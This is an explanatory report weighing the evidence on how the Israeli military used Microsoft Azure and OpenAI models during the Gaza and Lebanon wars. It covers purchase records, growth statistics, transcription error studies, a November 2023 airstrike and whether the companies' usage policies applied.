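# The dispute over Microsoft and OpenAI models in Israeli military targeting

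## What the Israeli military bought, and how the AP and other reporters know

On 18 February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war* that the Israeli military's use of artificial intelligence from Microsoft and OpenAI rose after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and, by the AP's count, had reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. A companion article by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, cited an intelligence officer who said the military compiled intercepted calls and messages on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and could cross-check them with its own systems for proposing targets.

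Unlike the weapons that armies have long paid private firms to build to order, Azure and the OpenAI models are general-purpose products, which Microsoft sells to businesses of every kind under published rules on customer use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the AP that this was the first confirmation that commercial AI models were being used directly in warfare, and called that warfare unlawful. The Israeli military responded that its AI tools produced targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". Microsoft declined to comment at the time. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported.

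The dispute is partly about the facts of what the military bought and how it used those purchases. The evidence on purchases is much better than the evidence on use.

### The customer and the product

The attackers of 7 October killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Israel went to war in Gaza to eradicate Hamas, and also fought Hamas's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. By February 2025, health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon had counted more than 50,000 dead. The Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) holds the overall Microsoft account for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which fought the war. The IDF's Unit 8200 intercepts communications and breaks codes.

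Microsoft's Azure business rents computing to customers, who store data in its data centres, run programs on its computers and use ready-made AI services such as translation and speech-to-text. Microsoft has reportedly invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and offers OpenAI's models through a service called Azure OpenAI. Many of OpenAI's customers use its models this way. They contract with and pay Microsoft, and send their text to a model running on Microsoft's platform. OpenAI could therefore tell reporters that it "does not have a partnership with the IDF" while the IDF was a heavy user of its models.

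### Two sets of documents

Three reports published on 23 January 2025, before the AP's, drew on internal documents that the investigative outlet Drop Site News had obtained and shared. Drop Site published Grim and Ahmed (2025), *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers*. The Guardian published Davies and Abraham (2025), *Revealed*. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call jointly published *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The documents included commercial records from the ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. When the three reports give the same number, it usually comes from the same document, so their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations.

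AP reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The reporters also reviewed what they called internal company data and documents. It is unclear from that description how much of the material overlaps with the January leak.

The January documents add a breakdown of the AI services. Translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption during the first year of the war, according to +972 Magazine, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, about a quarter. The military also bought a speech-to-text tool and a tool for analysing documents. It had begun buying GPT-4 in August 2023, two months before the war. Grim and Ahmed likewise put translation and Azure OpenAI together at almost 75 percent.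 Davies and Abraham are more cautious, putting OpenAI's share at a quarter "at one stage in 2024" rather than across the year. None of the three reports makes clear whether "consumption" means money billed or work done. A service with a high price per request would make up a larger share of the bill than of the work.

### Contracts and subscriptions

The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, a longer version of the AP's text, contains most of the commercial detail. One three-year contract between Microsoft and the ministry began in 2021 and was worth $133 million, which made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. Microsoft classed the Israeli military as an "S500" client, its label for its most important customers worldwide, and at least nine Microsoft employees in Israel worked on the account. The service agreements covered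 at least 635 subscriptions, listed under divisions, units, bases or project code words.

The 635 subscriptions need not mean 635 units or projects, because an Azure subscription is an account for billing and administration, and one team can hold several. The military's way of buying helps explain the total. Grim and Ahmed write that the ministry acts as an umbrella customer, but individual departments have their own budgets and can sign their own contracts.

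Between October 2023 and June 2024 the ministry also agreed to buy 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy for about $10 million. A source who had served in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's developers worked so closely with the unit before the war that he thought of them almost as soldiers. Grim and Ahmed reported that further support projects worth $30 million were under consideration in 2024. They could not establish the total value of the relationship from their documents.

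In September 2026, *Revealed* (Shehadi, 2026), a report for Middle East Eye, disclosed that Microsoft had signed a contract worth about $125 million with the Israeli government in 2024. *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, a Turkish retelling in the strongly anti-Israeli outlet Haksöz Haber, gives the sum as $125.4 million and describes a software licensing deal. It traces the deal to the finance ministry's report on the 2024 budget, published in March 2025, which included the contract in a long list of defence ministry commitments. Judging by the dates and the similar amounts, this may well be the renewal of a three-year contract from 2021, which would have expired in 2024.

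Microsoft did not confirm which services the 2024 contract covered, and they may have had little to do with AI. The ministry's agreements with Microsoft include Office and Windows licences, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, and an army needs many such licences. The $133 million contract, which Microsoft and the ministry agreed two years before the war, may also have had little to do with AI. Its size is evidence of a close commercial relationship, which nobody disputes.

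### What the growth figures count

The multiples drew more attention than the contracts did. Four of them are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Reported growth | What it counts | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 200 times, in March 2024 | Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI | "before the week leading up to" 7 October 2023 | Associated Press |
| 7 times, in October 2023 | Monthly consumption of Azure AI services | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
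| 64 times, by March 2024 | Monthly consumption of Azure AI services | September 2023 | Davies and Abraham |
| 20 times, since October 2023 | Consumption of GPT-4 | The pre-war period, which for GPT-4 began in August 2023 | +972 Magazine |

The 200-fold and 64-fold increases both describe March 2024, and both could be correct for the same records if they use different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military used 100 units of AI services in September 2023, or about 25 a week, and 6,400 units in March 2024, or about 1,600 a week. Monthly use then rose 64-fold. If the military used only 8 units in the last week before the attack, average weekly use in March was 200 times as high as in that week. Using the busiest week of March instead would widen the gap further. The AP's wording leaves unclear whether its baseline was the week before the attack or some period before that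 week, and it may also have counted a different range of products from the January leak. These are only possible explanations, and neither newsroom has published one.

The figure of 20 for GPT-4 is lower than 64 because it compares the war months as a whole with the period before them, whereas 64 compares one very busy month with one quiet month. It also has the weakest baseline of the four figures, because the army had been able to use GPT-4 for at most ten weeks when the war began, and new customers are often still trying a product out at that stage. Almost any serious adoption would have produced a large multiple, even without a war.

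The reported multiples don't show how much the military used these services, because none of the reports states the starting quantity. If the military spent $500 on Azure's AI services in September 2023, a 64-fold rise brings the monthly bill to $32,000, which is negligible in a defence budget. If it spent $50,000, the bill comes to $3.2 million, not far below the monthly average of the entire $133 million contract. The figures do show when use grew. It rose sevenfold in the month the war began, which is hard to attribute to ordinary commercial growth. A further ninefold rise between October and March shows that the military kept finding work for these tools after the first emergency had passed. The multiples don't show what that work was, since translating intercepted calls and translating procurement paperwork would both increase the recorded use.

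### Storage

The AP did give an absolute figure for storage. It reported that the data the military kept on Microsoft's servers "doubled between that time and July 2024" to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). "That time" is ambiguous because the AP's preceding sentence mentions both March 2024 and the eve of the war. If the AP meant the eve of the war, which is more likely, the data grew from about 6.8 petabytes to 13.6 in nine months. If it meant March, the doubling took four months, and the pace was more than twice as fast.

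The January reports give two further figures that also look inconsistent but could both describe the same steady growth. Grim and Ahmed report that storage rose by more than 155 percent between June 2023 and April 2024. Davies and Abraham report that average monthly use in the first six months of the war was 60 percent above the average for the four months before it. When a quantity is rising, comparing its end points always gives a bigger increase than comparing averages. For example, if storage starts at 100 units in June 2023 and grows by 15.5 units every month, it reaches 255 the following April, a rise of 155 percent. Its average is about 123 for June to September and about 201 for October to March, a rise of 63 percent, which is close to the reported 60.

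That line has no jump in October 2023, so the leaked storage figures, as published, fit steady growth that began before the war about as well as they fit a wartime surge. The case for a surge rests on other evidence. According to the AP, the military's use of Microsoft's computing servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. And Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the army's central computing unit, Mamram, told a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024 that the ground invasion had overwhelmed the army's own systems, so the army went "outside, to the civilian world" for capacity.

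The storage total also doesn't show how many people or conversations the data concern. The AP compared it to 350 times the memory needed to store every book in the Library of Congress, but recorded speech and video take up far more space than text.

### From purchases to purposes

In May 2025, Microsoft confirmed the purchases in broad terms, acknowledging that it had supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israel/OPT* (2025). The documents contain little about what the purchases were for.

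The leaked documents name some of the customers. Unit 8200 and the Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal arm, bought Azure services. Microsoft's technology also supported "Rolling Stone", a system for managing the population registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The customer most suggestive of a link to targeting is Ofek, an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets for airstrikes. +972 Magazine lists Ofek as a user of Azure services. Davies and Abraham, working from the same leak, specify that Ofek used Microsoft's suite of communications and messaging systems during the Gaza offensive. Ofek may have used these for ordinary office communication, so a record of its purchases is a reason to ask questions but falls well short of proof that Azure helped to pick a target.

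According to the documents, about a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which are cut off from the internet and public networks. Armies keep secret work on such systems, so +972 Magazine reasonably took this as strengthening the possibility of operational use in combat or intelligence. But much secret work has nothing to do with choosing targets, and the magazine could not tell from the documents whether GPT-4 ran on air-gapped machines.

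For more definite information, the reporters relied on sources who were nearly all anonymous. Two sources in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from Azure for gathering intelligence. Seven sources in the ministry, the army and the arms industry described a growing dependence on civilian cloud companies for operations in Gaza. Dembinsky, an exception, spoke under her own name. She credited the cloud providers with "very significant operational effectiveness", but she did not say which company had done what, and the logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services all appeared behind her. The army's spokesperson had told the magazine in August 2024 that classified information stayed on the IDF's own segregated networks. The magazine disputed this because it had found that the army kept some intelligence from its surveillance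 of Gaza on Amazon's servers.

In the AP's published story, the link to targeting comes from one intelligence officer who worked with the systems. He told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate what it gathered through mass surveillance, and that it could then check the results against its in-house targeting systems, and vice versa. He used Azure to search large bodies of text, for instance to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Azure could also find people giving each other directions, which the military's own AI could then help to turn into a location. His testimony is first-hand and specific, and it fits the heavy spending on translation, but it is one man's account of what the systems allowed, and later retellings have made it more definite. By September 2025, an AP text reprinted by Value The Markets as *Microsoft reduces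 Israel's access to cloud and AI products* said the military "then cross-checked" the intelligence with its targeting systems, whereas the officer had said that it could.

The evidence is even weaker for OpenAI's models. The officer mentioned Azure but did not name a model. The company data that the AP reviewed showed heavy use of OpenAI models but did not identify which ones. GPT-4 could plausibly have been used, since language models are good at tasks like picking out directions from large volumes of conversation. But Davies and Abraham could not establish whether OpenAI's models had played any part in combat or intelligence work, and none of the soldiers quoted in these reports describes using one.

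## What it means for a model to be used in targeting

Targeting is the process by which an army finds, identifies, checks and approves a person or place for attack. The officer who told the AP about searching intercepted conversations on Azure was describing an early part of it. Whether his work counts as using a commercial model in targeting depends on what the phrase means, and the dispute often merges three claims:

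- A model chooses targets: it takes in data and puts out a name or an address to attack.
- A model processes intelligence that people or other systems then use to choose targets.
- A model serves an organisation that also conducts strikes, and may do nothing more warlike there than translate invoices.

Sales records are enough to show that the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models. Showing that a model processed intelligence for targeting requires a record of the work or testimony from someone who saw it. One officer gave the AP such testimony about Azure, saying the military could check Azure's output against its own targeting systems. None of the AP's sources said that a Microsoft or OpenAI model had chosen a target. The AP's evidence therefore supports the claim that the models processed intelligence for targeting, more firmly for Azure than for OpenAI's models.

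Descriptions of this evidence are often stronger than the evidence itself. The Associated Press wrote of concerns that companies had not developed the models "to help decide who lives and who dies", which a reader could easily take to mean that the models now decide it. Khlaaf's statement that commercial models are in direct use in warfare is accurate if intelligence work is part of warfare, as armies generally treat it. Her criticism of technology companies for enabling unethical and unlawful warfare doesn't depend on a model choosing targets, because a wrong translation can get a person killed even if the translator has no say in the decision.

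### From an intercepted call to a strike

No published account follows a single call through to a strike. The sequence below combines what officers told the AP, in the longer version published by the Irish Examiner, with Human Rights Watch's (2024) findings on the military's digital tools. Real cases presumably skip some steps and repeat others.

| Step | What happens | Reported commercial tools |
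|---|---|---|
| Recording | Israeli intelligence intercepts a call, text or audio message | Azure, for compiling the material |
| Transcription | Software turns speech into text | Azure |
| Translation | Software turns Arabic into Hebrew | Azure |
| Search | An officer looks for terms, patterns or people giving directions | Azure |
| Cross-checking | The military compares the results with its in-house targeting systems | Azure supplies material for the comparison |
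| Review | Analysts examine the proposed target, and an Arabic speaker checks the translations | None |
| Approval | Officers weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and decide | None |

The cross-checking works in both directions, so the military can presumably also search the calls for a name or address from an in-house system. The AP does not specify which in-house systems the officer meant, but the two best known are Lavender and Gospel.

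Lavender ranks people by scoring each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, an intelligence officer who had used it told the AP. The score is based on intelligence such as intercepted phone calls and the person's family tree, for instance whether their father is a known militant who served time.

Human Rights Watch traced the probable method to a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. Its developers start with people the military already suspects. An algorithm identifies the characteristics those people share, then looks for them in the rest of the population, whose status nobody has confirmed. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, gives examples of what might raise suspicion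 in such a system, including being in a chat group with a suspected militant and frequently changing phone or address, though many civilians change both when war drives them from their homes.

Because the training data contain suspected militants and unknowns but no confirmed civilians, the developers can't tell from those data alone how often the system gives a civilian a high score. According to reports that Human Rights Watch cites, officers set the score above which they may mark a person as a target, and a lower threshold makes the list longer by adding weaker candidates. An article for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, puts Lavender's reported error rate at ten percent and infers that it may have misidentified thousands of civilians as Hamas members. The inference makes sense if ten percent is the share of people wrongly included on a list of tens of thousands.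 In that case, the figure would not measure how many militants the system missed.

Gospel, which the military launched in early 2021, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. These include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and what analysts quoted in the press called "power targets", civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Less is known about how Gospel works. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

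These in-house tools come much closer to choosing targets than anything Microsoft or OpenAI is reported to have supplied. Human Rights Watch does not classify them as autonomous weapons, because a human separately decides whether to attack. But it argues that they raise problems similar to those of autonomous weapons, since users cannot check how the machine-learning tools reached a result and tend to trust them too much.

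### How much the human checks can catch

The Israeli military cites those human decisions in its defence. It told the AP that analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine them independently with high-ranking officers, and officials insisted that several layers of humans are always involved. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes a statement in which the military described its system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise called the use of tools such as Lavender and Gospel a very preliminary part of the process.

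Other accounts describe much less thorough checks. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) cites media reports of a perfunctory human check that lasted less than a minute. It also acknowledges that outsiders cannot determine exactly what the systems do, because the military has not opened them to inspection.

Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that checking and approving one airstrike once took as many as 20 people at least a day, whereas with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. If each strike still took 20 people one day, 200 strikes a week would require 4,000 working days of review, or about 570 people working seven days a week. The military may have added many reviewers, since it called up reservists for the war, and AI may have shortened the preparation of each case without weakening the final check.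 If neither explains the difference, each strike received less human attention than before.

He also doubted the quality of that attention. Over-reliance on AI can harden people's existing biases, he told the AP, and keep them from investigating on their own. Some reviewers may be lazy, but others may be afraid to reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. An officer who rejects a good recommendation may have to answer for it alone, while the blame for approving a bad one is shared with the system and several colleagues.

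Mimran's two positions are compatible, because Lavender and Gospel can come early in a long process and still shape everything after them. Several layers of approval help most when each looks at different evidence, since a second and third officer add little if they read the same faulty translation as the first.

The military says it has produced more targets without losing accuracy, but the AP's reports include no figures from the military that would allow a check. Even if the claim is true, attacking ten times as many targets at the same error rate would result in ten times as many mistakes.

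### Errors in translation and transcription

One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. This is the investigation's best evidence that language software affected targeting, because he was describing mistakes he had seen himself. But the AP does not identify the translation software or report whether any of the mistakes led to a strike. Azure is a reasonable guess, since translation made up about half of the military's use of Azure's AI services, according to +972 Magazine, but the military could also have had its own translation software.

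The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. This rule would catch many mistranslations if officers followed it, but the system's design makes the review easy to skip. Mednick and colleagues report that a person's profile shows the time of an intercepted call and the names and numbers of the people on it, but that officers must take an extra step to hear the audio or read a translated transcript. It is also unclear whether the rule covers every call that contributed to a Lavender score or only the calls officers cite when they propose the target.

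Some errors may not involve language. An officer told the AP that the data attached to people's profiles were sometimes wrong, and that the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. The AP doesn't explain how that happened or whether a commercial product was involved. Another soldier said AI might flag a house whose owner has links to Hamas but lives elsewhere, so humans must confirm who is inside before the military hits it.

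The AP also raised the possibility that a model could invent text. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can add words nobody said, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California who was speaking for himself, asked whether anyone should base such decisions on things a model might be making up. His question applies to any generative model involved in those decisions. The company data that the AP reviewed do not show which OpenAI models the military used, so it is not known whether it used Whisper.

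The best-known test for text invented by Whisper is now mostly of historical interest. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used English recordings of 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they checked by hand the transcripts that differed and were longer than what the speaker had said.

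Researchers found that Whisper had invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. Of the faulty transcripts, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names and relationships, or false claims of authority. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added lines about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12.

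Such errors are rare, but they are a particular problem in searches of intercepted calls. An officer who searches millions of sentences for talk of weapons will retrieve the invented mentions along with the real ones, so false passages can make up a much larger share of the search results than of the whole archive.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through Microsoft's own speech-to-text service in January 2024 and found no comparable invented text. The result is relevant because the leaked documents list a speech-to-text tool bought through Azure, which may well have been Microsoft's own. But the comparison favored Microsoft, because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper failed, and another program might fail on different ones.

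### Newer tests on Arabic

Arabic adds difficulties that the English test could not measure. People write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk on the phone in dialect, and developers have trained speech software mainly on the standard language. Written Arabic also leaves out short vowels. *SHAMS* (Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues, 2026), a set of test recordings that includes urban and rural Palestinian speech, gives the example of b-q-d-r, which can mean "according to", "I can" or "I estimate". A program that translates from the transcript alone has to guess the meaning from context.

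The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) measured rates of 15.55 percent for a recent version of Whisper on standard Arabic and 32.53 percent on Levantine, the group of dialects spoken in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. On some other dialects, Whisper produced far more words than anyone had spoken.

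Newer products make fewer errors. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems on 120 hours of Arabic speech in October 2026. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 had a word error rate of about 7 percent on standard Arabic, 20 percent on Syrian and 23 percent on Lebanese. On Lebanese, OpenAI's gpt-transcribe had a rate of 30 percent and Whisper had 45 percent. The researchers work for EchoNova, a Dubai company that makes one of the twelve systems, but they reported that Microsoft's model beat their own on Lebanese. The test did not include Palestinian speech.

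These rates overstate how often a transcript would mislead someone, because dialects have no standard spelling and a transcript can count as wrong just for spelling a word differently. Still, if a current Microsoft model performs this poorly on Lebanese Arabic, the products on sale in 2023 probably did no better.

Whisper invents text in Arabic too. *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025) reports that it inserted stock phrases such as "subscribe to the channel", typically where the speech was incomplete, several people were talking or music was playing. Khaled and colleagues counted 131 runaway transcripts from Whisper in 53,597 clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent version of Whisper invented text for 87 percent of test recordings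 that contained no speech. Phone intercepts are likely to include a lot of silence and noise. However, a phrase about subscribing to a channel is unlikely to make anyone a target, and none of these studies tested intercepted calls. For Palestinian and Lebanese conversations, misheard words are probably a more common danger than invented text.

### The strike of 5 November 2023

The AP described one strike in detail, under the heading "The human toll of AI". Late on 5 November 2023, Hoda Hijazi was driving away from the fighting on Lebanon's southern border with her mother, Samira Ayoub, and her daughters Rimas, 14, Taline, 12, and Liane, 10. Hijazi's uncle Samir Ayoub, a journalist, was travelling with them in a separate car. An Israeli airstrike hit Hijazi's car near the town of Ainata. Her uncle pulled her out alive, but her mother and daughters died.

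Two videos establish much of what happened. A shop's security camera recorded the family shortly before the strike, and Human Rights Watch (2023) could make out two women in the front seats and at least two young girls in the back. The next day, the Israeli military released footage of the strike with a statement that its jets had "struck just over 450 Hamas targets". The AP matched the road in that footage to satellite images of the place where the girls died, 1.7 kilometres from the shop.

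The videos do not establish what the people who ordered the strike could see. The family believes Israeli drones must have seen the children. Ayoub said he had told the girls to play outside, in front of the car, so that a drone overhead would see them.

On the evening of the strike, the military said it had hit "a suspicious vehicle containing several terrorists" and was examining a claim that civilians were inside. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a military target nearby and called for an investigation of the strike as an apparent war crime. The military later told the AP that officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome".

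Another source, who had knowledge of the strike, confirmed to the AP in a message that it was a mistake but did not elaborate. An intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped to pinpoint all targets over the past three years. In this case, he said, AI had likely pinpointed a residence, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. The car later drove away, and people in the target room would have decided to attack. He said something could have gone wrong at any stage. Earlier faulty information could have pointed to the wrong residence, or the military could have hit the wrong vehicle.

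Most of the officer's account is conditional, and it reads as a description of how such strikes usually work, applied to this one. The AP does not report that he took part in the strike or had seen its file. The two errors he suggested would have different causes. If the military had the wrong house, the error could have come from the intelligence, and possibly from a transcript, a translation or an in-house AI system. If it had the right house but followed the wrong car, the error would more likely have come from the surveillance or the people in the target room.

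A military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used during the airstrike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target or had been wrong. The denial doesn't contradict the officer, who said AI had helped earlier, in finding the residence.

No published evidence ties a Microsoft or OpenAI product to this strike. The officer's remark about all targets makes it plausible that some AI system contributed, but he was speaking of AI in general, and his remark could be true even if the military used only its own systems. The AP's sources said it is extremely hard to tell when AI has caused an error, because the military combines it with so many other kinds of intelligence. To find out whether Azure played a part, an investigator would need to know which intercepts, if any, led the military to the house or the car, and which software had transcribed, translated or searched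 them.

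## Whether the companies' rules allowed this use

The charge that the Israeli military's use of these products broke the companies' own rules rests on three premises:

1. Output from the companies' models entered targeting.
2. A usage policy prohibited that.
3. The same policy bound the Israeli military.

One intelligence officer's testimony supports the first premise for Azure, but the support for OpenAI's models is much weaker. The other two premises have to be considered together because OpenAI and Microsoft publish different rules. A ban in one company's policy does not show a violation by a customer who accepted only the other company's policy.

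### OpenAI's changing policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The Intercept took this to rule out any official use by a defence ministry. But an army that used GPT-4 to summarise catering contracts could have argued that the ban did not apply because the work was not dangerous. That argument would have been much harder to make for intelligence work during a war.

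The Israeli military reportedly began buying access to GPT-4 in August 2023. OpenAI's ban on military use stayed in place for about five more months, including the first three months of the war. If OpenAI's policy bound the military, a breach is easiest to argue for this period.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy during a larger rewrite, which it said would make the policy clearer. It kept an instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that OpenAI still barred everyone, including militaries, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. Felix would not say whether the rule on harm covered all military use, and later said OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that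 align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that the new wording might let OpenAI support a military's operational infrastructure as long as the application did not directly involve developing weapons, narrowly defined. Transcribing and searching intercepted calls would count as such support. Suchman thought it disingenuous to treat this work as separate from weapons, since a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Google made a comparable change in February 2025, when it dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, as Mednick and colleagues reported.

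OpenAI's current policy, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. It bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without OpenAI's review and approval. A direct customer that ran intercepted calls through an OpenAI model without approval would now breach the policy even if no one was harmed.

With approval, a customer might be able to use the models even in targeting. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI described targeting-related uses as "not categorically disallowed", but promised heightened scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the process. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force and refuses to support war crimes or mass domestic surveillance. It defines "domestic" as covering a government's "own population or other people within its jurisdiction".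 This definition does not settle whether Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank count as being within Israel's jurisdiction, and therefore whether the surveillance rule would protect them.

OpenAI now also works directly for the US defence department, which the government has renamed the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a February contract for classified systems that permits use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A March addition bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the July principles also apply to this work. None of this governs past sales to Israel, but it shows that OpenAI no longer treats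 military work in itself as off limits.

### Which company's rules bound the ministry

OpenAI replied that it has no partnership with the IDF. This rules out only a direct relationship, and leaves open whether OpenAI knew that the military was using its models and whether it would have objected. OpenAI did not answer +972 Magazine's questions about what it knew.

In February 2025, *For Online Services*, the part of Microsoft's standard terms that covers cloud products, required customers using generative AI services to follow Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and the Azure OpenAI Code of Conduct. The clause does not mention OpenAI's usage policies. Microsoft monitors use of the models for violations of its own code and product terms, and does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts.

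Microsoft made a commercial choice to apply its own rules to OpenAI's models on Azure. When Azure customers use models from other companies, such as Meta or Mistral, the provider sets the licence terms, according to Microsoft's documentation.

The Pentagon appears to have been in the same position. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, citing Wired, reports that the US military experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year and said it was subject to Microsoft's terms. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft (2025) likewise named its own Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct as the rules binding the Israeli defence ministry.

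There is some evidence, however, that OpenAI regards its rules as covering Microsoft's customers. In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its restrictions, which include bans on facilitating war crimes and genocide, apply to "users and deployments of OpenAI services". That would include Microsoft's customers if Azure OpenAI counts as such a deployment. But OpenAI mentioned neither Microsoft nor Israel in the letter, and a company cannot normally hold a customer to terms the customer never accepted.

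Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI could still have required it to impose similar restrictions. If so, Microsoft may have breached that agreement even if the Israeli military complied with its own terms. The customer terms don't settle this, because they don't cover dealings between the two companies. OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires platforms to get its approval to give third parties direct access to its models. But this rule came long after the disputed sales, and it controls who may offer access rather than what their customers may do.

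The third premise probably fails for OpenAI's policy, based on the published terms. The overlap with the "military and warfare" ban is embarrassing for OpenAI, but the Israeli military probably did not breach the ban. By Microsoft's own account, the premise holds for its rules, so the charge there depends on what those rules prohibit.

### What Microsoft's texts prohibit

Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy is short and does not mention armies, weapons or surveillance. Customers may not use a service illegally or "to violate the rights of others". They also may not use it where its failure could cause death or serious injury, unless they follow a section on "High-Risk Use". That section requires them to design their applications so that an error does not reduce safety below a "reasonable, appropriate, and legal" level, and to cover Microsoft's costs if someone sues.

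The High-Risk Use section is about malfunctions, which would include a mistranslation that sends a missile to the wrong house. It does not cover a strike on the intended house that relied on a correct translation, because in that case the service worked.

Microsoft had a separate, much stricter code for OpenAI's models. In November 2024, its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibited processing or generating content that "can inflict harm on individuals or society". It also prohibited making decisions without "appropriate human oversight" if they could lead to physical injury, and "ongoing surveillance" of a person without that person's valid consent. Customers had to register and could use the models only for the purposes they had stated in their request to Microsoft. If the ministry followed this procedure, its request should record the purpose it gave for using GPT-4, but the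 published reporting does not include the request.

On 26 February 2025, eight days after the AP investigation, Microsoft introduced a single Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. The timing may be a coincidence, as the company says it wanted to align with emerging regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. The April 2025 version forbids customers to use Microsoft's AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society".

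The new code replaced earlier codes for generative AI, face analysis and synthetic speech. Those codes don't appear to have covered speech-to-text or ordinary translation, and translation was the AI service the military used most on Azure. The Acceptable Use Policy, which contains no general ban on harm, may therefore have been the main restriction on translating intercepts for more than a year of the war. The new code doesn't cover plain data storage, because storage is not an AI service.

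Microsoft's public summaries blur these differences. In May 2025 the company wrote that its terms prohibit use of its cloud and AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". This wording goes further than the Acceptable Use Policy, because it bans harmful use of the whole cloud, but it is weaker than the AI code, which covers uses that *can* inflict harm.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its closing report of June 2026, describes the same rules as prohibiting "certain uses" and gives the example of "uses that facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations". It has no sentence like the earlier one about harm. Between the two statements, The Guardian reported that the military stored recordings of Palestinians' calls on Azure, and Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services.

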